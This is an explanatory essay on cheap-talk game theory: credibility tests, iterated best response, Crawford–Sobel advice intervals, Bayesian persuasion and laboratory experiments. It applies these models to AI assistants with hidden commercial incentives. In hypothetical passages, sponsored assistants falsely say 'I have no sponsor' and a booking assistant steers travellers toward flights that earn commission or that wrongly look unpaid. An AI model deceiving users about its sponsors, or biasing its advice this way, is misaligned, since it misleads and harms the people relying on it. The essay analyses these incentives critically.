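Farrell and Rabin use the game to argue that people may not reveal information even when they have no incentive to lie about it.

*Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* (Lai and Lim, 2018) tested this reasoning in a laboratory. In one game, a speaker of type *s* or type *t* got 20 if the listener learned the type and 30 if the listener did not. The listener got 30 for learning the type and 20 otherwise. Some speakers could say only "my type is *s*" or "my type is *t*", while others could also say "I won't tell you my type". Full revelation was less common when speakers had the third option. In a second game, withholding the type would have raised the payoff of type *s* from 20 to 50 but lowered that of type *t* from 20 to 10, so a listener who heard "I won't tell you my type" could guess that the speaker was type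 *s*. With the same three messages, full revelation was more common in this game than in the first, as the theory predicts.

### The same speaker can be credible on one point and not on another

A speaker's interests can make some of her claims credible and others not, as with the broker and her fund. Franke and colleagues show this with a guessing game. A judge tosses a coin, and only Alice sees how it lands. Bob has to guess, and Alice wins if he is wrong. Before he guesses, she may announce "heads" or "tails", truthfully or not. Bob should ignore her, since she wants him to guess wrong.

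Now suppose that the judge sometimes tells Alice that it is "share time" instead of tossing the coin. If Bob guesses this correctly, they both win. If he confuses share time with a toss, they both lose. Alice's payoff comes first.

| What happened | Bob guesses "heads" | Bob guesses "tails" | Bob guesses "share time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Tails | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
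| Share time | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alice is no more honest than before, but Bob should believe her if she says that it is share time. If her claim is true, she wins only if he believes it. If it is false and he believes it, she is certain to lose, whereas she could have won if he had guessed the coin wrongly. He should still not believe her when she says "heads", but he can infer that the judge tossed the coin, because otherwise she would have said "share time".

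A booking site's assistant may be in Alice's position. The operator's and the traveller's interests conflict over which flight she buys, but both want the booking to go through. She can therefore believe the assistant if it tells her that her passport number is missing a digit, even if she doubts its advice about airlines.

### Farrell's test

Turning these intuitions into a general definition of a credible message is harder than it looks. Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, proposed an influential definition. Farrell calls a message that nobody sends in a given equilibrium a neologism. The listener will still understand it, because the players share a language. A neologism is credible if being believed would give the speaker more than her equilibrium payoff in every state where the message is true and in no state where it is false. An equilibrium passes Farrell's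 test if no neologism is credible.

The test gives sensible results for all three of Sally's games. In the first, suppose Sally babbles and Rayco always offers the undemanding job. If she says "my ability is high" and Rayco believes her, she gets 2 instead of 0 if the claim is true, and 0 instead of 1 if it is false. She gains only if it is true, so the claim is credible and babbling fails the test. In the second game, Sally would also gain from the claim if her ability were low, getting 2 instead of 1, so the claim is not credible and babbling passes. In the right-to-silence game, saying "I won't tell you" raises her payoff from 2 to 3 whichever task is efficient, so the equilibrium in which she reveals everything does not pass the test.

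In some games no equilibrium passes the test, so the test makes no prediction. Farrell acknowledged this weakness, and Lai and Lim note that these games include the standard example of a speaker who wants to exaggerate a little.

The test can also reject claims that a listener ought to believe. Matthews, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1990) examined tests of this kind in *Refining Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, and Franke (2009) discusses a counterexample of theirs in *Signal to Act*. Suppose an engineer knows which of two designs will work, and a manager can fund either or neither. The engineer wants funding even for the wrong design.

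| Design that works | Fund A | Fund B | Fund neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| B | 3, 0 | 4, 3 | 1, 2 |

Without advice, the manager funds neither design, because that is worth 2 to him and funding one at random is worth 1.5. Suppose the engineer says "A will work". Her claim fails Farrell's test because, even if B were the design that works, she would rather he believed her and funded A, which gives her 3, than funded neither, which gives her 1. But in that case she would have no reason to say "A", since she could truthfully say "B will work" and get 4, so the manager should believe her.

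### Comparing a claim with the alternatives

The counterexample suggests comparing each message with the other things the speaker could say, not just with what happens in the equilibrium. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker outlined a definition of credibility along these lines in 2006, and Anton Benz and Robert van Rooij developed related models that also start from the literal meaning of messages. On Franke's reading of Stalnaker, we suppose that the listener would take any message literally, and ask when each message would be the speaker's best choice. A message is credible if it is her best choice in at least one state and is true in every state where it is her best choice. "A will work" is credible because the engineer would choose it only if A worked.

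This definition also has a problem, because a listener who believes every credible message can give the speaker a new reason to lie. Franke takes an example from Roger Myerson and from Matthews and colleagues. In the engineer's case, there are now three designs, A, B, and C, each equally likely to be the best. She most wants to build B if A is best, C if B is best, and A if C is best.

| Best design | Fund A | Fund B | Fund C | Fund none |
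|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5 | 5, 4 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |
| B | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 5, 4 | 1, 4 |
| C | 5, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 1, 4 |

She can say "it's A or B", "it's B or C" or "it's A or C". If the manager takes "it's A or B" literally, his best choice is to fund B, which is worth 4.5 to him on average. By the same reasoning, he funds C after "it's B or C" and A after "it's A or C". The engineer can therefore get her favourite outcome by telling the truth. If A is best, she says "it's A or B", and the manager funds B. If B is best, she says "it's B or C", and if C is best, she says "it's A or C". She has no reason to lie, so all three messages are credible.

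But the manager can also work out that she says "it's A or B" only if A is best, so he should fund A when he hears it, and get 5 instead of 4. Once he does this, an engineer who knows that C is best will want to lie and say "it's A or B", because she would most like him to fund A. The messages were credible only as long as the manager didn't think about why she had chosen them.

### Iterated best response

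Franke extends this reasoning with a model called iterated best response. The model begins with a naive listener who takes every message literally, though it can also begin with a naive speaker who picks a true message at random. It then adds a speaker who chooses the best messages to send to that listener, then a listener who responds as well as possible to that speaker, and so on. A message is credible if no speaker in the sequence uses it when it is false.

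In the coin game, the sequence goes as follows:

1. A naive Bob believes whatever Alice says.
2. Expecting this, Alice says "tails" when the coin lands heads and "heads" when it lands tails. If it is share time, she says so.
3. Expecting this, Bob guesses the opposite of whatever she says about the coin, but still believes her about share time.
4. Expecting this, Alice tells the truth about the coin, so that Bob will guess wrong.
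5. Expecting this, Bob believes whatever she says, and the sequence begins again.

Alice says "share time" only when it is true, so that message is credible, but "heads" and "tails" are not. The engineer's three messages aren't credible either, because she says each of them falsely at some point in the sequence.

Franke argues that Matthew Rabin's older definition, published in 1990, is too strict for cases like these because it requires the listener to allow for anyone who might conceivably want to mislead him. In one of Franke's examples, a claim much like "it's share time" fails Rabin's definition because speakers in other situations might use it to avoid their worst outcome, even though they would do much better by telling the truth.

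Credibility in Franke's sense concerns only a message's literal meaning. At step 4, Alice deceives Bob by telling the truth. Michael's admission that he ate "some" of the cookies also counts as credible because it is true, although he uses it to mislead. A lie counts against a message's credibility even if it leaves the listener better off. A listener who finds a claim credible in this sense still has to ask what the speaker has left out.

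Real people don't follow such a sequence forever. Franke and colleagues argue that people start from whatever stands out and take a few steps from there, and they cite an experiment by Ariel Rubinstein and others as evidence. One player hid a prize behind one of four doors labelled A, B, A and A, and another player looked for it. Random choices would give each door 25 per cent, but 40 per cent of hiders and 45 per cent of seekers chose the third door. One explanation is that the door marked B and the two end doors stand out, and many players on both sides reasoned from these to the remaining door. Franke and colleagues treat the literal meaning of a message as the same kind of starting point.

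The model also explains how deception is possible. If speaker and listener knew each other's interests and could reason without limit, the listener would foresee every trick. Deception therefore requires some limitation in the listener, and Franke and colleagues suspect that he usually just doesn't know that the speaker's interests differ from his own. Even a clever traveller is like Bob at step 1 if she has never heard of the operator's commission.

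Schwarz, in *RSA vs IBR*, objects that Franke's listeners settle on an interpretation too quickly. Suppose a listener hears that "some" students passed and thinks "not all" twice as likely as "all". In Franke's model, he settles on "not all". Schwarz argues that he should be only two-thirds confident of it, and prefers the Rational Speech Act model, in which listeners revise their probabilities instead of choosing an interpretation. Someone deciding how far to trust an adviser needs those probabilities, even though both models reach the same result in this example, with the Rational Speech Act model taking a little longer.

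### "I have no sponsor"

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether anyone pays for its recommendations, and it answers "I have no sponsor". She can't check this, but she knows that 30 of every 100 such assistants have a sponsor. (The figures in this example are invented.) Assume every assistant without a sponsor says so when asked.

If the assistants' answers follow their sponsors' interests, a user who hears "I have no sponsor" should still put the chance that the assistant has one at 30 per cent. A sponsor gains most from an assistant that users think has none, so all 30 sponsored assistants will give the same answer as the other 70. A naive user who believes the answer will wrongly lower her estimate to zero.

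Now suppose half of the sponsored assistants won't give the false answer. Then 85 assistants in 100 say "I have no sponsor", 70 of them truthfully and 15 falsely. The user's estimate should fall to 15 in 85, or about 18 per cent.

| Sponsored assistants that deny it | All assistants that say "I have no sponsor" | Chance that one of them has a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 100 | 30% |
| 15 of 30 | 85 | 18% |
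| 3 of 30 | 73 | 4% |

If a fraction *p* of assistants have sponsors and a fraction *q* of those deny it, the chance that an assistant that denies having a sponsor actually has one is *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*). This chance also depends on how common sponsors are. If 80 of every 100 assistants had sponsors and half of those refused to lie, a denial would lower the user's estimate only from 80 to 67 per cent.

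The assistant's words are the same in every row of the table, but the estimate changes with what the user knows about how often sponsored assistants lie. With human speakers, the user could draw on experiments in which some people refuse to lie even when lying would benefit them. With a language model, "refusing to lie" means that its training or instructions make it unlikely to give the false answer, and the user needs evidence of that from somewhere other than the answer. Even a model that never gives an answer it has reason to think false could be wrong about its sponsor. An operator might put a sponsor's products at the top of the search results the model reads, without telling the model why they are there.

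The same reasoning applies to anything speakers say about their own honesty. Honest and dishonest advisers both want the client to believe "I'm only thinking of what's best for you", so the claim has the same defect as "my ability is high" in Sally's second game. Adding warmth or detail doesn't make it more credible if a dishonest adviser can add them just as easily. However, a user can normally believe "I do have a sponsor", for the same reason that she can believe "I owe you money".

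Franke and colleagues suggest that a trustworthy speaker might instead offer specific information that the listener can use. Peter is in love with Joan and wants to know whether she feels the same way. Anyone who wants his attention can claim to be Joan's best friend, true or not. If someone instead tells him that Joan loved the chocolate he gave her, and this turns out to be right, he has a better reason to listen to that person again.

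## How much information survives as interests diverge?

Sally's claims about her ability were credible if she wanted the job that suited her and worthless if she wanted the one that paid more. Many conflicts of interest are milder. An adviser who earns a fee on a fund may want his client to invest a little more than she should. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such an adviser can credibly give her a rough idea of the right amount but never the exact figure, and that the idea gets rougher as his bias grows.

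In the simplest version of the model, the state *t* is the share of her savings that the client should put into the fund. The adviser knows *t*, while the client knows only that it is equally likely to be any share from 0 to 1. After hearing him, she invests a share *a*. Her loss is (*a* − *t*)², so doubling her error quadruples her loss. His loss is (*a* − *t* − *b*)², which is smallest when she invests *b* more than she should. Both know *b*. Her best response to any statement is to invest the average of the values of *t* for which he would make it.

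### Why the adviser can't name the exact share

Suppose the bias is 0.04 and the client believes any figure the adviser gives her. If the right share is 0.30, he wants her to invest 0.34, so he says "0.34". If she learned to subtract 0.04 from his figure, he would say "0.38".

If she can work out *t* from his message, she will invest exactly *t*, so he would do better by sending the message that belongs to *t* + 0.04. The same argument applies to any bias above zero, so no equilibrium reveals the exact share, whatever code they use. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, an adviser who favours military intervention tells the president that this particular conflict is unusually serious instead of admitting that he is an interventionist.

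### Why she can believe a vaguer claim

Suppose the bias is 0.12 and the adviser says only "low" or "high". If the client takes these to mean that the right share is below or above one half, she invests 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". An adviser who knows that the right share is 0.45 wants her to invest 0.57. That is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so he says "high", and he does the same whenever the right share is above 0.38.

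Once the client realises this, she takes "high" to mean "above 0.38", and invests 0.69 after "high" and 0.19 after "low". The adviser then prefers to say "high" whenever the right share is above 0.32. The cut-off keeps falling, by half as much each time, and settles at 0.26, where the client invests 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high". An adviser who knows that the right share is exactly 0.26 wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both investments. He prefers "low" for any smaller share and "high" for any larger one. Neither the client nor the adviser has a reason to change, so this is an equilibrium, and the client can believe both messages.

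The adviser is as willing to lie as before, but he can no longer choose the size of his lie. When she believed exact figures, he could add 0.12 to the truth. Now his only lie moves her investment by 0.50. If the right share is 0.20, he would like her to invest 0.32. The truth leaves her 0.19 short of that, and a lie would take her 0.31 past it, so he tells the truth.

### Each interval is longer than the last by 4*b*

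With a smaller bias, the adviser can divide the range from 0 to 1 into more than two intervals and say which one contains the right share. Take two neighbouring intervals that meet at *t*, the lower of length *L* and the upper of length *M*. The client invests the midpoint of whichever interval he names, so she invests *t* − *L*/2 or *t* + *M*/2. If the right share is exactly *t*, he must be indifferent between the two. Otherwise he would misreport the shares just to one side of the boundary. The investment he wants, *t* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between hers:

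*t* + *b* = ½ [(*t* − *L*/2) + (*t* + *M*/2)] = *t* + (*M* − *L*)/4

This gives *M* = *L* + 4*b*. If the intervals had equal lengths, an adviser at the boundary would prefer to name the upper one. Lengthening the upper interval by 4*b* raises its midpoint by 2*b* and therefore raises the halfway point between the two investments by *b*, which cancels out his bias.

If there are *N* intervals and the first has length *L*, their lengths are *L*, *L* + 4*b*, *L* + 8*b* and so on. They must add up to 1, so *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1. Since *L* has to be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if

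*N*(*N* − 1) < 1/(2*b*)

| Bias | Most intervals possible |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 |
| From 0.083 up to 0.25 | 2 |
| From 0.042 up to 0.083 | 3 |
| From 0.025 up to 0.042 | 4 |

A single interval covers the whole range, so the client learns nothing from it. An adviser who wants her to invest 25 percentage points too much therefore can't tell her anything credible, even though they agree that she should invest more when *t* is higher.

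Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium divides the range into intervals in this way, and that the result holds for many other payoffs and probabilities, though the lengths then follow a different rule. Sobel's lecture slides outline why the number of intervals is finite. Suppose the client might make either of two investments, depending on what the adviser says. At some value of the right share, the adviser is indifferent between them. He brings about the smaller investment only when the right share is at or below that point. The smaller investment is an average of such shares, so it is no higher than that point either. The larger investment must exceed the amount the adviser wants there, which is *b* higher. Any two investments therefore differ by at least *b*, and only a limited number fit between 0 and 1. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*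 (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem itself was correct.

### Two biases compared

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the intervals for several biases before testing language models on this game. If *b* is 0.04, then 1/(2*b*) is 12.5. Four intervals are possible because 4 × 3 = 12 is less than 12.5, but five are not because 5 × 4 = 20 is more. The first interval has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and each of the others is 0.16 longer than the one before. If *b* is 0.12, then 1/(2*b*) is about 4.2, which allows only two intervals, and the second is 0.48 longer than the first.

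| Bias | The right share is between | Length | The client invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 and 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 |
| 0.04 | 0.18 and 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 |
| 0.04 | 0.51 and 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 |
| 0.12 | 0 and 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 0.12 | 0.26 and 1 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

When the right share lies in an interval of length *L*, the client's average squared error is *L*²/12. The share falls in that interval with probability *L*, so her expected squared error is the sum of *L*³/12 over all the intervals. This is 0.0132 when the bias is 0.04 and 0.0352 when it is 0.12, compared with 0.0833 if the adviser babbles. The square roots of these figures give her typical error in each case, which is about 11, 19 and 29 percentage points of her savings.

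An adviser who wants her to invest only 4 points too much thus leaves her about 11 points off in either direction. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives a formula that helps explain this. The expected squared error is 1/(12*N*²) + (*N*² − 1)*b*²/3. The first term is the error with *N* equal intervals, and the second is the error added by making them unequal. With a bias of 0.04, the two terms are 0.0052 and 0.0080, so most of the error comes from the unequal intervals. The adviser can be quite precise when he tells her to invest little, but when he tells her to invest a lot, she learns only that the right share is in the upper half.

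She would do better to let him choose the amount. He would invest *b* too much, and her squared error would be at most *b*², which is 0.0016 for the smaller bias and 0.0144 for the larger. She would have to promise not to correct his choice, because otherwise he would adjust for the correction. Jain and Roy note that when the conflict is small, a decision maker can do well by letting the expert choose freely up to a cap.

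### Which equilibrium should we expect?

Even if a client knows her adviser's bias, she can't be sure he will tell her as much as he credibly could. The game has a babbling equilibrium, in which his statements convey no information, and an equilibrium for every number of intervals from two up to the maximum. With a bias of 0.04, the adviser and client might use four, three or two intervals, or he might tell her nothing useful.

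Before the adviser learns *t*, he and the client both prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Her investment is right on average whatever the intervals are, so his expected loss is always hers plus *b*². Vaguer advice makes her errors larger without raising her average investment, so it increases his expected loss as much as hers.

Farrell's test doesn't help here because it usually rejects every equilibrium of this kind. Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Sobel proposed a weaker test, which applies only to the adviser whose client should invest nothing. An equilibrium fails if he would prefer that she knew for certain she should invest nothing. Suppose the bias is 0.12, so he wants her to invest 0.12. If they babble, she invests 0.50. If she knew the truth, she would invest 0, which is much closer to what he wants, so babbling fails. With two intervals, she invests 0.13 after "low", which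 is almost exactly what he wants, so that equilibrium passes. In this version of the model, the test always selects the equilibrium with the most intervals. According to Sobel's slides, the same prediction follows if lying makes the speaker even slightly worse off, or if some speakers always tell the truth and some listeners always believe them.

Blume and colleagues are more cautious about whether people would talk in intervals. When a speaker and listener share a language and want the same thing, they can use words with their ordinary meanings. A biased speaker could announce which interval the state is in, but this isn't an obvious way to talk, and the two may struggle to agree on the same intervals. A client who hears "you should invest quite a lot" can't know that "quite a lot" starts at 0.26. The intervals are better understood as a limit on what the adviser can credibly convey than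 as a description of how he will talk. In experiments, both people and language models tend to reveal more than this limit.

### More than one question at a time

The 0.25 limit applies to advice about a single quantity, and a speaker with a much stronger bias may be credible when comparing two. Suppose a hotel's assistant wants guests to think as highly as possible of both the hotel's rooms and its location. Each is equally likely to deserve any score from 0 to 1, and the two scores are independent. The assistant can't credibly praise either, because it would always claim a perfect score.

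But the hotel can credibly say whether its rooms or its location is better. If guests hear "our rooms are the best thing about us" and believe it, they expect a score of 2/3 for the rooms and 1/3 for the location. If they hear the opposite, they reverse the scores. The total is 1 either way, so a hotel that cares only about the total gains nothing by lying. The comparison reduces the guests' expected squared error for each score from 0.0833 to 0.0556. If bookings depended more on the rooms than on the location, the hotel would be tempted to praise the rooms every time, and guests would have to trust the comparison less.

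### When the listener doesn't know the bias

So far the client has known exactly how much more the adviser wants her to invest. In practice, this bias may vary with circumstances that neither can observe. In Jain and Roy's main example, a company is deciding how much capacity to build for a new product. The regional manager knows local conditions but wants more capacity than headquarters does, especially if demand is strong. Nobody knows demand yet, so the manager's credibility is limited by the average bias that the public forecast implies. A forecast of strong demand makes her account of local suppliers less credible, even though the forecast contains no information about them.

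Headquarters may therefore gain by publishing a less precise forecast. In one case, a fully informative forecast would let the manager credibly distinguish five levels of local conditions if demand was weak, but none if it was strong. With the best forecast Jain and Roy found, she could distinguish four levels after one of the forecast's two possible results and two levels after the other.

More often, the adviser knows his bias and the client doesn't. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found that in many cases both would be worse off if a regulator made him reveal it.

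An invented example shows how this can happen. The client knows that her adviser wants her to invest either 0.3 more than she should or 0.3 less, and thinks the two equally likely. If he has to reveal which, his bias is too strong for anything he says to be credible, and her expected squared error is 0.0833. If he keeps it secret, his advice can still be informative. An adviser who wants her to invest more says "high" whenever the right share is above 0.2, and one who wants her to invest less says it only above 0.8. Since she can't tell which kind she has, she invests 0.34 after "low" and 0.66 after "high", and her expected squared error falls to 0.0577.

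Disclosure ends this arrangement because it changes how she responds. If she knew that he wanted her to invest more, she would take "low" to mean "below 0.2" and invest only 0.1. He would then say "low" less often, she would invest even less when he did, and soon he would stop saying it.

Commissions usually push in one direction, towards spending more. Li and Madarász found that secrecy can help even then, because it lets the more biased adviser communicate more precisely. The less biased adviser may also gain, but only if the two are biased in opposite directions. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) reports a related result for experts who may or may not have evidence to show. If the decision maker knows that an expert is biased, she treats his silence as a sign that he is hiding something, and she makes a worse decision when he has nothing to report. Disclosure hurts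 her in this way if the bias is small.

Secrecy about an assistant's incentives can also distort its advice. Suppose an assistant earns nothing from airlines but its users suspect that it might. When the more expensive flight is better for a traveller, an honest recommendation will look like a paid one. A developer that wants users to trust the assistant may therefore have a reason to steer them towards the cheaper flight even when it is the wrong one.

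These results also assume that the listener knows which biases are possible and how likely each one is. The client in the example doesn't know which way her adviser leans, but she never takes his words at face value. Many users of AI assistants have never considered that a recommendation might earn someone a commission. Disclosure would correct their misplaced trust, an effect the theory leaves out. Experiments are needed to determine how people respond to disclosure.

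### Speakers who commit in advance

The adviser also loses because he cannot tell the client the exact share. With a bias of 0.04, his expected loss is 0.0132 + 0.0016 = 0.0148. It would be only 0.0016 if he always told her the truth and she believed him. He would willingly commit to telling the truth before he learns *t*, but once he knows it, he wants to exaggerate.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a speaker who commits to a reporting policy before he learns the state. The listener sees the policy, and the speaker must follow it whatever he learns. Under these conditions, the fund adviser would choose complete honesty. His loss is always the client's plus *b*², so the best policy for her is also the best for him.

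A speaker who wants the same action in every state would choose differently. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation's tests and witnesses, and the law requires him to report the full result.

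With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor can win more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

| Result | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | Convicts |
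| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | Acquits |

Of the 60 defendants in the first row, half are guilty, so the judge is willing to convict them. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does what the prosecutor prefers when she is indifferent. In practice, he could break the tie by making the investigation slightly more accurate.) She convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She understands the situation correctly but gains nothing from the investigation, because she decides 70 cases correctly, as she would have by acquitting everyone.

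Results that favor the prosecutor persuade the judge because the prosecutor must also report results that don't. If the prosecutor could report whatever he liked, he would say "guilty" every time, and the judge would ignore him and acquit all 100 defendants.

Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that commitment is a strong assumption, but list several situations where it is reasonable. US law requires prosecutors to hand over material evidence that favours the defence. Medical researchers must register clinical trials before enrolling patients, and a software company that offers a free trial lets customers see the result. Commitment also removes the problem of babbling, because the policy determines what each message means.

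Commitment can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) describes a head of state who wants a firm to invest as much as possible in the country. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. She announces what kind of report the central bank will publish, but the bank follows the announcement only with some probability. Otherwise, she secretly chooses what it publishes. The firm can make a large investment (2), a small one (1) or none (0), and makes the large one only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the economy is good.

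| Chance that the bank follows the announcement | Best report for the leader | Firm's average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Partly informative | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 67% | Fully informative | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 67% | Uninformative | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The firm does best in the middle row. Because it suspects interference, good news persuades it only if the official report is very accurate, so the leader has to commission one that is. If the bank is any less reliable than in that row, even a perfect report can't persuade the firm to make a large investment. Lipnowski and colleagues also cite a result by Daehong Min for Crawford and Sobel's game, in which both speaker and listener do better with some chance of commitment than with none.

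### Is an AI assistant a committed speaker?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk is the better model for AI advisers, because such advisers usually answer after seeing the relevant facts and can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders have verified. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls prior commitment an unrealistic assumption for dialogue. In its method, the persuading model instead describes during the conversation what types of speaker it might be, such as honest or dishonest, and the listener takes this into account. By contrast, *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) bases its benchmark on Bayesian persuasion.

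There is a good argument for the second view. A human adviser can decide to be honest and then change his mind when the truth turns out to be against his interests. An assistant's weights and instructions are already in place when the traveller asks about flights. They determine when it recommends the more expensive one, and that rule applies to her question without anyone at the booking site looking at her case and deciding what to say. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the other side of the conversation, the party making the decision. It treats a fully automated system as fully committed, and one that relies on human judgement as not committed at all.

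But the judge could see how the prosecutor had designed the investigation, whereas users usually can't see an assistant's instructions. Suppose the prosecutor chose the investigation in advance but kept its design secret. If the judge assumed that it was the one in the table and convicted whenever it pointed to guilt, the prosecutor would instead choose one that always pointed to guilt. The judge would realise this and acquit everyone, just as if the prosecutor had made up the result afterwards. A policy that the speaker fixes in advance is no more credible than cheap talk if the listener can't see it and the speaker was free to choose any policy.

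An ordinary user, then, is usually safer treating the assistant's statements as cheap talk. The operator chose the instructions knowing that the user wouldn't read them, and can change them at any time. Even if the operator publishes them, the user needs some assurance that the assistant uses them and does what they say. If she is unsure how likely that is, she is in roughly the same position as the firm reading the central bank's report.

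A recommendation policy may not help a traveller even if she can see and verify it. Suppose the more expensive flight is the right one for 30 of every 100 travellers, and the site openly recommends it to those 30 and to 30 others. If wrongly booking either flight is equally bad, travellers who get the recommendation have no reason to reject it, but on average following it leaves them no better off than booking the cheaper flight.

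Bayesian persuasion also assumes that the expert tells the truth and only chooses which parts to reveal, but a language model may not be truthful. Eric Neyman raised this problem when the economist Karthik Tadepalli asked on the forum LessWrong, in *Bayesian Persuasion?* (2022), whether the theory could help people learn from a persuasive AI. Neyman thought that getting an AI to be truthful was the much bigger challenge. He also pointed out that people choose an AI's reward function, whereas the theory takes the expert's interests as given.

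*Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022) distinguishes between what a speaker might commit to finding out and whether it commits to reporting it truthfully. A booking site could make the first commitment without the second, for example by letting an auditor confirm which data its assistant receives. If the assistant never learns which airlines pay commission, it can't use that information when it compares flights, although the site could still instruct it to favour a particular airline.

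Repeated conversations can also replace some commitment. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) analyses a speaker who repeatedly advises a listener who never learns whether the advice was right. It finds that what the speaker can achieve is closely related to what he could achieve in a single conversation with partial commitment. The judge, for instance, could count results even if she never learned who was guilty. If she expected 60 in every 100 to point to guilt and 95 did, she would know that the prosecutor had abandoned his policy.

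Because the assistant's policy stays fixed until someone changes it, a researcher can ask it the same question thousands of times, with and without a commission at stake, and see how often the recommendation changes. A traveller who books two flights a year can't do this.

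## Do people lie and doubt as much as the theory predicts?

According to Crawford and Sobel's theory, a client should ignore what an adviser says if his bias is large enough. Economists can test this in a laboratory, where they set the bias by choosing how much each side earns from each outcome.

John Dickhaut, Kevin McCabe and Arijit Mukherji published the first direct test of the theory in 1995, according to a survey by Blume and colleagues. In each round, a speaker saw a number from 1 to 4 and sent a message naming one number or a range. The listener then chose a number from 1 to 4. Listeners earned most by matching the true number, but speakers preferred them to choose a different one, and the experimenters varied the gap between the two. Four speakers and four listeners played twelve rounds in changing pairs. Listeners chose numbers closer to the truth and earned more when the gap was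 smaller. No equilibrium matched people's behaviour when it was larger.

This design made it hard to tell whether listeners believed the messages. A listener who ignored every message would do equally well by choosing 2 or 3, so a listener who heard "2" and chose 2 may or may not have believed the message.

### Five numbers and four biases

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, used a game that separates the two more clearly. The speaker saw 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and sent the message "The number I received is", followed by one of these numbers. The listener then chose any whole number from 1 to 9. A listener earned 110 points for matching the true number, about 84 for missing it by two and about 40 for missing it by four. The speaker's points fell in the same way as the listener's choice got further from the speaker's target,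 which was the true number plus a bias. If the bias was 4 and the true number was 3, the speaker wanted the listener to choose 7.

The participants, mostly undergraduates in Los Angeles, knew the bias and could look up both sides' payoffs. No two played together more than once. The table gives the correlations between the true number (the state), the message and the listener's choice (the action). A correlation of 1 means two of these rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated. Each cell shows the prediction of the most informative equilibrium, followed by the result.

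| Bias | What the speaker can credibly distinguish | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All five numbers | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 1 or 3 from 5, 7 or 9 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 from the rest | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

All three correlations fell as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But with a bias of 4, the messages were still informative and listeners still responded to them, whereas the theory predicts uninformative messages that listeners ignore. Economists call it over-communication when speakers reveal more of the truth than they would in the most informative equilibrium.

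The two middle rows are weaker evidence of it. A speaker who can credibly convey only that the number is 5, 7 or 9 still has to send a message, and Cai and Wang's predictions assume that the speaker picks one of those three numbers at random. If speakers always named the highest number in the group instead, the predicted correlations between state and message would be 0.87 and 0.71, close to the observed 0.90 and 0.73. Listeners' choices in these rows also followed the truth slightly less closely than predicted. The bottom row doesn't have this problem, because babbling is the only equilibrium there and the predicted correlation is zero in every version of it.

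### Exaggeration and half-belief

With a bias of 4, speakers mostly exaggerated. Of the 580 messages that listeners saw, 63 per cent overstated the number, 29 per cent were true and 8 per cent understated it. Speakers could also select several numbers, in which case the computer sent one of them at random. Vagueness was less common than exaggeration. In another session, speakers could send a message such as "7 or 9" without the computer picking one number, and did so in 157 of 496 rounds.

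| Message | Times sent | Average true number | Listeners' average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Listeners discounted the higher numbers, but not by enough. After every message except "1", their average choice was too high. They earned about 66 points a round, although they could have earned about 72 by ignoring the messages and always choosing 5. Cai and Wang's counts imply that a listener who knew how speakers used each message could have earned about 77. The messages therefore contained useful information, but listeners lost more by trusting them too much or responding erratically than they gained from that information.

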